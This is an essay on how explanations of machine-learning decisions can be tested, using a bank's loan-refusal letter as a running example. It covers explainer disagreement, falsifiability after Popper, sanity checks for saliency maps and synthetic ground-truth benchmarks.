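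Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explainers have in common. If one explainer's top two features are late payments and inquiries, and another's are late payments and short history, their feature agreement is one half. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign.

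They then compared six explainers on four datasets. One was COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so one explainer tended to rank features high that the other ranked low. Disagreement was generally stronger for German loan applications, which have 20 features. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

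On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked whole segments, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based explainers ranked individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. So how much two explainers disagree depends partly on what the tester counts as a feature.

To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 other people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. Each person saw five pairs, with each explanation labelled with the name of the method that produced it. In 68% of answers, people said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose, they picked SHAP 67% of the time and a method called Gradient × Input only 7% of the time.

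About a third of their reasons concerned the explainer's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Neither kind of reason involves checking the explanation against the model.

The paper reports that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve such disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work and were asked a follow-up question about it. Seven had personal rules of thumb and five had no method. The other two suggested measuring fidelity, but they would then have had to choose a measure. In the journal version's abstract, Krishna and colleagues (2024) say more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

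More recent evidence points the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. About half had chosen their method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. The survey does not replicate the earlier study, because the researchers did not watch people choose between conflicting explanations. *XALIGN* (2026), a proposal for comparing explanations visually, still cites the interviews by Krishna and colleagues as its evidence that disagreement is common.

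Most people in the newer survey also said that explanations had helped them. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that those who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

### Does agreement show that an explanation is correct?

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) defend a version of the idea that agreement between explainers is a reason for confidence. Scientists often trust a result more when several methods with different weaknesses produce it, because the same error is unlikely to affect every method. Schuster and Boge apply this reasoning to explainers with the same goal, which should give nearly the same explanation of the same output. These explainers should also give different explanations of clearly different outputs, since explainers that always agree may be agreeing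 for the wrong reason.

They think this is necessary for trusting an explanation but not sufficient, because the explainers may all agree and still be wrong. They therefore first test each explainer on its own, requiring it to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. The second requirement is important because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, an explainer can be perfectly stable by returning the same explanation for every input. An explainer that gave late payments as the reason for every refusal would be very consistent, and two such explainers would always agree.

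Agreement is also weak evidence when explainers are built alike. Krishna and colleagues found that certain gradient-based explainers consistently agreed with each other, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. It would be surprising if those two disagreed much, so their agreement adds little. Agreement can even mislead when a feature is a suppressor variable. An auditor could find that several popular methods all assign it importance, but he would be wrong to conclude that it is associated with default.

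A developer can train a model so that explainers agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training, so that it doesn't surprise people later. The resulting explanations may be right, for instance if the training produces a simpler model that is easier to explain. But the auditor could no longer treat the agreement as independent evidence, because the developer trained the model to produce it.

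Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong, and the disagreement can be useful. In the loan example, the Shapley list puts the late payments first, while removing one factor at a time puts the short history and the heavy use of credit first. The one-at-a-time scores add up to 13.5, but the applicant is only 9.5 above the reference, so some of the factors must interact. *XALIGN* likewise treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

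Schuster and Boge could reply that the two lists have different goals, since they make a shared goal a precondition. But their examples of a goal are broad, such as explaining a single decision or the system as a whole, and both lists explain a single decision. To know whether two explainers should agree, the auditor needs to know what each one's output is meant to show, in about as much detail as a faithfulness specification would give. Schuster and Boge also say that their study is purely conceptual, and that future experiments would have to determine how far their kind of robustness goes along with correct explanations.

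### Can the use of an explanation settle which test to use?

Some researchers have drawn pessimistic conclusions from this. Shanklin and colleagues quote one conclusion that certain faithfulness measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and cite another that faithfulness may not be a sensible design goal, at least for graph neural networks, which process data about connected items. They reply that an explanation's purpose can justify choosing one specification over another. Relevant considerations include what the explanation is meant to explain, what the rules require the provider to disclose, and why they require it.

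They try this out on the choice of reference applicant. The letter should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, so it makes sense to compare her with someone who only just qualified. That comparison also shows her more clearly where she fell short, and an official example of how to select reasons uses a similar benchmark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated the procedure with an applicant at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

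The choice of reference could easily change the letter. Suppose people who only just qualify have as many recent inquiries as the refused applicant. The inquiries then contribute nothing when she is compared with them, and the second reason in the letter would be her short history or her heavy use of credit, which are tied at 2.

Shanklin and colleagues have less success with the joint effect and end up without a rule for it. Baseline Shapley splits the effect between the two factors, which avoids counting it in full for both. But the letter is also supposed to direct the applicant to the problems that matter most, and splitting the effect can leave the most useful correction out of the letter. They also consider naming the factors whose correction alone would help most, but this fails if a model adds a penalty when *either* of two things is wrong. When both are wrong, fixing only one leaves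 the penalty in place, so neither would get any credit for it. They leave the choice of assessment and aggregation to future work.

So in their own example, the letter's purpose helps settle the reference, but it doesn't help settle whether the heavy use of credit belongs in the letter. That is less than the auditor needs, but it is enough to show that faithfulness is usable, because each of the six letters has a definite score once someone states which claim the bank is making.

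The complaint about reliability is harder to answer this way, because deciding what to measure does not ensure that a test measures it well. If a tester gives a 22-year-old applicant the 15-year credit history of a reference applicant, the resulting record describes a person who could hardly exist. The model's output for that record may be poor evidence of how it treats real people. Shanklin and colleagues mention that removing features can create inputs unlike the real data, but they treat the reliability of measures as a separate question from what justifies choosing a measure.

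Who makes the choice also matters. Shanklin and colleagues cite an earlier warning that such ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest. The bank could cite sufficiency to defend its letter, the applicant's expert could cite comprehensiveness to attack it, and both could have done the arithmetic correctly.

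## Under what conditions can an explanation be refuted?

The bank's letter doesn't specify what result would prove it wrong. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, described a similar problem with some theories he encountered as a young man in Vienna. He once told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child's case, and Adler immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority, without having seen the child.

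Popper then imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both, since each man might have needed to prove to himself that he dared to act. Popper came to see it as a weakness that the theory always fitted, though its admirers thought this a strength. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would seem slightly out of place during an eclipse, and astronomers would have refuted it if they had found no such shift.

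Karl Popper concluded that a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He gives an example in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not an empirical statement, because nothing could refute it, but "It will rain here tomorrow" is. He did not think irrefutable statements were meaningless, and some may even be true.

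### Three sentences to a refused applicant

Suppose the bank sends the applicant one of these sentences:

- "We considered your overall profile."
- "Income was important."
- "With $5,000 more income and all else equal, we would have approved you."

"We considered your overall profile" rules out almost nothing. It would be false if the bank had refused the applicant without looking at her application. But it fits nearly any model that takes in the whole application, including one that processes forty entries and refuses her because of a single late payment.

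"Income was important" is hard to refute because the bank has not said what "important" means. The sentence seems to rule out a model whose estimate never changes with income. But if an auditor raises the applicant's income and the estimate stays the same, the bank can reply that income mattered in combination with her debts, or that it matters for most applicants. The sentence also fits both a model that counts a higher income in her favour and one that counts it against her, much as Adler's theory fitted both men.

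The bank's claim that another $5,000 of income would have got her approved is wrong if the model still refuses her when somebody adds $5,000 to the income on her application. A single run would settle it. The claim leaves open whether $1,000 would have been enough, or whether she could have paid down her cards instead. If the bank added that no smaller increase would have been enough, an approval at $4,000 would also prove it wrong.

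Popper was mainly interested in universal laws, which one observation can refute but no number of observations can prove. The $5,000 sentence concerns a single case, so one run could show whether it is true. His asymmetry matters more for general claims, such as a vendor's assurance that a higher income never raises the estimated risk. One applicant could refute this, but a thousand who fit it would not prove it. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. If the bank tells the applicant that *some* change to her record would have got her approved, one successful change would prove the claim, but a failed change would not refute it.

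### What a refutation needs

An explanation can be refuted only if a refuting result is conceivable and someone is able to look for it and recognise it. The list below combines the work of several authors, none of whom gives it in this form. It starts with a bank that shows a regulator a chart of SHAP scores, averaged over many applicants, in which late payments rank highest.

1. **A stated claim.** Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, argue that feature attributions do not by themselves form a hypothesis about a model, although they can be evidence for one. So the bank has to put its claim into words, for example "Late payments raise the estimated risk more than anything else."
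2. **A reference object.** The bank means the model's behaviour. If it meant borrowers, the regulator would have to find out who defaulted.
3. **A range of inputs.** Many applicants have no late payments. The bank might limit its claim to refused applicants who have at least one. If it names no range, it can dismiss any exception as a case it never had in mind.
4. **An outcome that would count against the claim.** The regulator could replace each entry in turn with the entry of someone who only just qualified. An applicant counts against the claim if replacing some other entry lowers the risk more than replacing the late payments does.
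5. **A threshold fixed beforehand.** The bank might accept exceptions for one applicant in ten. Popper insisted that people agree on the criteria of refutation in advance, and doubted that psychoanalysts had ever done so. A bank that chose its threshold after seeing 15% exceptions would probably choose 20%.
6. **A rival hypothesis.** Perhaps the model penalises negative entries of every kind, and late payments come out on top only because these applicants have so many of them. A claim can fail without a rival, but passing means little if the rival would have passed as well.
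7. **Access to run the test.** The regulator needs the applications and the version of the model that scored them. A claim about a model that the bank has since deleted is still falsifiable in Popper's sense, but nobody will ever refute it.

The kind of claim determines which test could refute it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim. Mathematical analysis can disprove a claim that a model has a certain formal property. A benchmark can disprove a claim that models of a certain type cannot do a certain task. A study with human subjects can disprove a claim that people can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

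Researchers do not always set up their claims so that evidence could refute them. Moshkovitz and colleagues include falsifiability in a checklist for explainability papers and cite earlier complaints that researchers often evaluate explanations by anecdote.

### From a very weak hypothesis to a strong one

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made the same complaint about research on neural networks. They think the main obstacle is a shortage of specific hypotheses that could turn out to be false. They also describe four others: researchers trust attractive pictures, do not check that their methods reflect the network, often do not quantify their findings, and seldom run experiments to see whether explanations help people.

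Leavitt and Morcos warn that pictures without numbers can work like a Rorschach inkblot test and reinforce what the researcher already believes. In an example they borrow, a researcher tries to find out what a neuron (a single unit of a network) does by having a computer generate the image that should excite it most. If the neuron responds to random static, the computer may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that actually excite the neuron. One of their case studies is saliency maps, some of which hardly changed when other researchers randomised the network that the maps were supposed to explain.

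They then take a hypothesis that nobody could refute and improve it three times. It concerns feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves in an image. The loan versions in this table are not theirs:

| Grade | Hypothesis in Leavitt and Morcos | A loan version |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | Payment history is at the heart of our model. |
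| Weak | If selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. | If payment history is important, the model should have an input for it. |
| Average | If the network needs selectivity for its best accuracy, switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy. | If late payments raise the estimated risk, removing them should lower it. |
| Strong | Switching off curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, switching off a combination should do more damage. | Removing late payments should lower the risk in proportion to their number. If the model counts negative entries of any kind, removing inquiries should lower it just as much. |

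"Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict. The weak version could fail, but it would prove little if it succeeded, because a network might contain selective neurons that it does not need. It also gives no baseline for how many selective neurons would appear by chance. The average version specifies an experiment and a predicted result. The strong version adds the size of the effect, the inputs that should show it, and a rival explanation that predicts a different result.

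Even the strong version has a weakness, which Leavitt and Morcos point out when discussing other people's experiments. Switching off a neuron shows what happens to a network that learned to work with it, but not whether networks have to learn selective neurons at all. To investigate this, they had trained networks with a penalty for one kind of selectivity. That selectivity proved largely unnecessary, and some networks did better with less of it. So a hypothesis can be precise enough to be refuted even when the proposed experiment tests only part of it.

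*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes that newer research on internal mechanisms comes closer to the paper's standard, but rates the hypotheses in that research as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. According to the paper, meeting the standard would require a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure.

### Refutation by degrees

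Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, agree that an explanation should risk being wrong. They require it to be precise enough for someone to define the conditions under which people would reject it. But they doubt that refutation is all or nothing, partly because any threshold for it is arbitrary. They prefer to treat each result as making a hypothesis more or less probable relative to its rivals.

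They use an existing measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains a result *R*:

power(*H*, *R*) = [P(*H* given *R*) − P(*H* given not *R*)] / [P(*H* given *R*) + P(*H* given not *R*)]

All these probabilities also take earlier evidence into account. A value of 1 means *H* explains *R* perfectly, 0 means *H* is irrelevant to *R*, and −1 means *H* would perfectly explain the absence of *R*. A good way to test two incompatible hypotheses is to look for a result that one explains and whose absence the other explains.

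Suppose an auditor knows that removing all of an applicant's late payments lowers her estimated risk. This fits both the claim that the model penalises late payments in particular and the rival claim that it counts negative entries of any kind. The auditor thinks the two claims are equally likely. He then replaces one late payment with an extra inquiry, which keeps the number of negative entries the same. He thinks there is a 95% chance that the estimated risk will fall if the first claim is true, but only a 5% chance if the rival is true.

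If the risk does fall, the probability of the first claim rises from 50% to 95%. Its power to explain the fall is (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. This approach shows how much a test result should count, but the threshold is still arbitrary because a regulator would have to decide whether 95% is enough to accept the claim.

Boge and Mosig take their own examples from medicine. In one, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in images of tissue and mapped the pixels that most influenced its output. The maps suggested that the network had learned to find cancerous tissue, but it might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. So the researchers ran a second experiment, using a stain to identify the tumour regions in the tissue, and the results agreed with the maps.

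Another network detects a genetic subtype of cancer. Its maps highlighted mucus-rich regions, which scientists already associated with that subtype. Boge and Mosig do not count this match as a test of the explanation, because researchers had used the known association to form the explanation. A bank would make the same mistake if it used lenders' dislike of late payments to guess that they caused a refusal, and then cited that dislike as confirmation.

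Boge and Mosig developed this standard mainly for scientists who use a model to learn about the world. The applicant's case is easier in one respect, because an auditor with access to the bank's model only has to run it again, whereas Schuhmacher and colleagues needed a laboratory experiment.

### Can a whole model pass a test of explainability?

A bank may also claim that its model as a whole is explainable. Merry and colleagues want to give regulators a way to check such claims, which people have usually judged by intuition.

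They treat a model as a graph, in which each node performs an operation and passes the result on. The developer divides the graph into parts and annotates each part with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for that hypothesis. The evidence may be mathematical. If one part computes *β*(age − 50)² plus a constant, with *β* positive, calculus shows that the risk it contributes is lowest at age 50 and rises on either side. The evidence may also come from an experiment, such as removing the part and observing what changes. The annotations must cover every node, and further annotations must explain how the parts combine. If someone can do all this, the model is inherently explainable.

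By this criterion, a simple type of model is not always explainable. A reader can understand a linear regression with five features because the five effects add up. With 10,000 features, the developer could still annotate every weight, but telling a reader that the 10,000 effects add up would not help them understand the model. With neural networks, it is also hard to know where to divide the model into parts. Even a small network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections.

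Merry and colleagues applied their criterion to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. They wrote an annotation for each of its 12 predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. One hypothesis was that each additional year of age raises the risk by 7–8%. The model's published coefficient for age could have contradicted this.

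The individual hypotheses are therefore refutable, but the claim that the whole model is explainable is harder to refute. Merry and colleagues say their criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. A bank can prove that its model is explainable by producing the annotations, but failing to produce them doesn't prove that the model is unexplainable. Merry and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the developer.

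They also let the audience decide which methods of checking are good enough. They argue that if readers accept the PREDICT explanation, this is evidence that the approach works. It is not strong evidence, since readers may accept a plausible explanation without checking it.

### Blaming the test

The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction, they also need auxiliary assumptions, for example that their instruments work. If a hypothesis *H* and assumptions *A* together imply a result, and the result does not occur, it follows only that *H* or at least one of the assumptions in *A* is false. This is called the Duhem–Quine problem.

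Suppose the bank blames the late payments for the high estimated risk, and an auditor replaces them with a clean payment record and finds that the estimate barely falls. The bank could reply that people with so many inquiries and such high balances nearly always have late payments too, so the altered application is unrealistic, like that of the 22-year-old with a 15-year credit history. The bank would then keep its explanation by giving up the assumption that the altered application is realistic.

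In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper admits that people can always avoid a refutation by adding an assumption or changing a definition, and that logic does not forbid it. He argues that scientists should therefore adopt a method that rules this out. He later accused Marxists of breaking this rule by reinterpreting both their theory and the evidence after the theory's early predictions had failed.

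Banning all such replies would be too strict, because sometimes the auxiliary assumption is false. But the auditor can also test the bank's reply, by looking for real applicants who have many inquiries, high balances and no late payments. If there are plenty, the altered application was realistic enough and the reply fails. If there are hardly any, the bank's objection is reasonable and the auditor needs a better test.

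Precise wording also leaves the bank with fewer assumptions to blame. The $5,000 sentence is about what the model would do with one specific application, so it does not matter whether such an applicant could exist. The bank could still object that the auditor used the wrong version of the model or mistyped the income, but both are easy to check.

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, ran into the same difficulty with a model that scores patches of tissue images for colorectal cancer risk. Their explanation of the model, put together from another team's analyses, included the claims that tumour cells invading fat raise the score and that well-organised tissue and immune cells go with lower scores. They then slid the patch across an image so that it gradually took in more of one feature. The score rose as the patch took in fat cells mixed with tumour,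 as predicted, but it also rose with healthy glands and with immune cells, and both of these results went against the explanation.

The researchers compare this to finding a black swan. But the explanation said only that low scores were "associated with" immune cells, and the researchers also saw many areas with immune cells that did score low. A few exceptions cannot refute an association unless someone has decided beforehand how many it allows. The evidence about glands is stronger, because the researchers often found very high scores there.

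For a larger test, Schirris and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, describe 132 patches and then use an explanation to predict whether the cancer model had scored each one high or low. Bad predictions could be due to either the explanation or GPT-4o, so they added two controls. The first, an absurd explanation about cows and camels, scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second reversed a simple explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. The simple explanation scored 0.62 and the reversed one 0.38, so GPT-4o did seem to follow the explanations it was given.

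The detailed explanation scored 0.62, the same as the simple one. The extra details may be wrong, or sorting patches into only high and low may be too crude to show their value. Schirris and colleagues suspect the sorting is too crude, but their experiment cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Explanations that are only roughly right

Many explanations are deliberately simpler than the model they explain and, as Afroogh and colleagues argue, cannot match it completely. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) compares such approximations to scientific models, which scientists use knowing they are inexact. If a single counterexample were enough to refute an explanation, all of these would fail.

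In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers tended to treat faithfulness as all or nothing and reject a method once they had found a counterexample. Since explanations are approximations, they expected that researchers could always find one. They proposed grading faithfulness instead, so that people could ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. The grade could differ between models, tasks and regions of the input space. For instance, an explainer might be reliable for applicants with long credit histories but unreliable for those with short ones.

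Grading could make explanations irrefutable again if a provider answered every failure by saying its explanation was only meant to be roughly right. To prevent this, the provider has to declare in advance how much error it will accept. Suppose the bank gives a regulator a simple points table and claims that it reaches the same decision as the bank's model for at least 95% of last year's applicants. One disagreement would not refute this. But if the regulator drew 100 of those applicants at random and found 12 disagreements, it would have good reason to reject the claim, because if the claim were true, fewer than one such sample in 200 would contain 12 or more. The regulator could also compare the table with the model on all of last year's applications and count the disagreements.

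The declared tolerance must not be so generous that a useless explanation would pass. If the bank had approved 95% of its applicants, a table that predicted approval for everyone would also meet the standard. The tolerance should at least require the bank's explanation to be more accurate than that table.

An overall error rate is also weak evidence about any one person. In the same example, every error could involve a refused applicant. Grading by region helps, because the bank can declare a separate error rate for the people it refused. The $5,000 sentence needs no tolerance, because it covers so little that it can be exactly right. The bank therefore cannot defend it against refutation by arguing that every explanation simplifies.

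### Judging explanations by their use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that explanations are useful models for prediction, manipulation and control. Researchers who hold this view do not have to find the one true account of what a network does. Merry and colleagues also define an explanation partly by its purpose. A pragmatist might therefore say the applicant should ask whether her letter is useful rather than whether it is true.

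A claim that an explanation is useful can also be refuted, as long as the provider says what it is useful for. If the bank says that its letters help people predict what would get them approved, researchers could show the letters to one group of applicants and not to another, then ask both groups to predict how the model would respond to changed applications. If the group with the letters did no better, that would be evidence against the bank's claim.

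But a false letter can be useful to the bank, for example if it reduces complaints, so whether an explanation is useful depends largely on whose purpose it is meant to serve. The applicant wants to know how to change the outcome, and the $5,000 sentence can help her only if the model would approve the changed application. So for explanations of behaviour, a pragmatist who cares about prediction and control will run much the same tests as someone who cares about truth. They are more likely to disagree about a network's inner workings, where different accounts may predict the same outputs equally well.

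## What happened when explanations of single decisions were tested?

An auditor can test the bank's explainer by copying the bank's neural network, replacing every weight in the copy with a random number, and running the explainer on the copy to get reasons why each applicant looks risky. The copy has learned nothing, so its estimates are meaningless. If the explainer still gives the same reasons as it did for the original, applicant after applicant, those reasons cannot come from anything the bank's model learned. The random copy is a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, and it serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial.

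### Explaining a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this control on networks that classify images. A saliency map, usually viewed as a heatmap, is a feature attribution that scores every pixel. Some of these maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Because objects have edges, people can easily mistake that output for an explanation of why a network recognised a bird.

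In one test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network, Inception v3, in 17 steps. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked down to those nearest the image, comparing the new map with the original after each step. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the false labels. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that if an explanation of a diagnosis stays the same after the diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

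The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Two others failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies its map by GradCAM's. The maps from both hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the test with shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit in the picture.

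The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the plus and minus signs when they compared the maps. With the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Without them, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird was still visible after several steps. This method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible even if the gradients are random. A person looking at the heatmap could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

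Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail their tests are unsuitable for debugging a model, but they did not present their results as conclusive about any method. They tested explanation methods, so their results cannot show whether a particular map is right or wrong.

### Was the control fair?

A saliency map can be correct even if it looks the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that each image in a standard set of handwritten digits contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, and the correct map for both networks would then show the digit.

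They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not. For example, they put a photo from one group of categories beside a photo from another, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from the first group. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, as the plain gradient did, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the picture for the random one.

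This shows that Guided Backpropagation sometimes depends on the model. But its maps of ordinary pictures may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so an analyst could not learn much from them. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example maps rather than similarity scores. They agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but think the test may be too weak to be useful. If two methods both pass, the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

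Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with how researchers score the test. Many use a measure of image similarity called SSIM, which compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch. One of the factors in it is

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*)

where *σ*_AB is the covariance of the two maps, *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are their variances, and *C* is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. The tester would take this as a sign that the explanation depends strongly on the model. An explainer that produced fresh random static every time would therefore do extremely well. Gradients are noisy, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to noise.

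Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too. This objection does not apply to the most damaging result, in which Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer.

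Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which covers parts of the image with a blurred copy and checks whether the model's output changes as the map implies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which passes the output backwards through the layers, did much better on the occlusion test than the gradient and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt the randomisation test. But a map that mostly traces edges could also do well on occlusion, because edges tend to be where the objects are. Binder and four of his co-authors had helped develop LRP, one of the methods that benefit from their argument.

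In the 2022 version, Binder and colleagues say the results show the "inadequacy" of the test for ranking methods. In the version published a year later, they say only that people can overinterpret the test if they use it as their primary criterion.

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two changes to make the test more reliable. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the comparison of two maps with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes once every weight is random. They report that both variants are more reliable than the original. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two changes.

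In 2026, researchers still use the test, but mostly as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says a method must pass both kinds of randomisation, but can pass both and still be uninformative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces new saliency methods, acknowledges the objections by Binder and colleagues and uses the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers instead of starting from the top. It scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. This avoids SSIM, but noise remains a problem because random static would still score almost perfectly.

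Passing the test would mean little for the bank, because an explainer that used the model's weights but got every sign wrong would also pass. Its output would still change whenever the weights did.

### Data with a known answer

To test whether an explainer correctly explains a model's decision, a tester needs to know the correct explanation, which ordinary datasets do not provide. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird photograph. The tester cannot assume that the outline of the bird is the correct explanation, because the network may also rely on the background. Researchers therefore create datasets in which they decide which features carry information.

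In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made small grey images containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a network had to tell a T in one corner from an L in another. In harder tasks, the shapes moved and rotated, or the answer depended on whether both shapes were lighter or darker than the background. The correct explanation was the set of pixels where the shapes could be.

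They compared sixteen explainers with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge filters, random noise and the image itself. Within a given task, most explainers performed similarly, and several did no better than the baselines. On smoothly varying backgrounds, one of the edge filters beat nearly every explainer, both when the shapes moved around and on the lighter-or-darker task. No explainer was best throughout. Two networks with similar accuracy on a task could get very different explanations.

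Clark and colleagues urge caution about the task with moving shapes, because they had to make the shapes unusually conspicuous for the networks to learn it. That probably helped the edge filter too. A larger problem is that they count some correct explanations as errors. Smooth backgrounds turn some background pixels into suppressor variables, which help the model although they carry no information of their own. An explainer that correctly identifies such a pixel as one the model uses gets a lower score. The results are therefore a reason not to treat an attribution as evidence about the world. They are much weaker evidence that explainers misrepresent what the model does, which is the subject of the bank's letter.

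*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses data that look more like a credit record. One of its datasets has 20 features, five that determine the answer and fifteen that are noise. The benchmark calculates the correct attribution from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. If the network had learned to use a noise feature, a faithful explanation would again score lower. The benchmark counts only cases that the network classified correctly, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

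Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead define the right answer by the model's behaviour. They train a network to tell apart 47 kinds of computer-drawn birds, reduced to silhouettes. They measure a wing's importance by how far the network's output falls when they remove it. They build on an earlier bird dataset whose training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a wing resembles the training data, unlike the 22-year-old with a 15-year credit history. They also turn the outlines into time series and add a separate table of numbers with three features.

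They report two main scores. The first, overlap, compares the explainer's distribution of importance with the true one, and a perfect match scores 1. The second is a version of the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and measures how well the explainer separates the pixels that matter from pixels drawn at random. It is the probability that the explainer ranks a random pixel from the first group above a random pixel from the second, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

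| Explainer | Birds: overlap | Birds: AUROC | Time series: overlap | Time series: AUROC | Table: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.71 | – |
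| T-SHAP, by region | – | – | 0.39 | 0.49 | – |
| T-SHAP, by window | – | – | 0.42 | 0.49 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.78 |

On the bird images, LIME has the worst overlap and the best AUROC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. The two methods get credit for finding the bird, but they do not correctly distinguish the parts that matter from the parts that don't. The three gradient-based methods have an AUROC close to that of random guessing.

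Some of the differences come from the settings. KernelSHAP used only 25 samples for each bird. For the time series, it treated every one of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, and the researchers simplified its reference data to save computation. Its score of 0.01 on the time series is weak evidence of how well it would explain a loan decision with twenty features.

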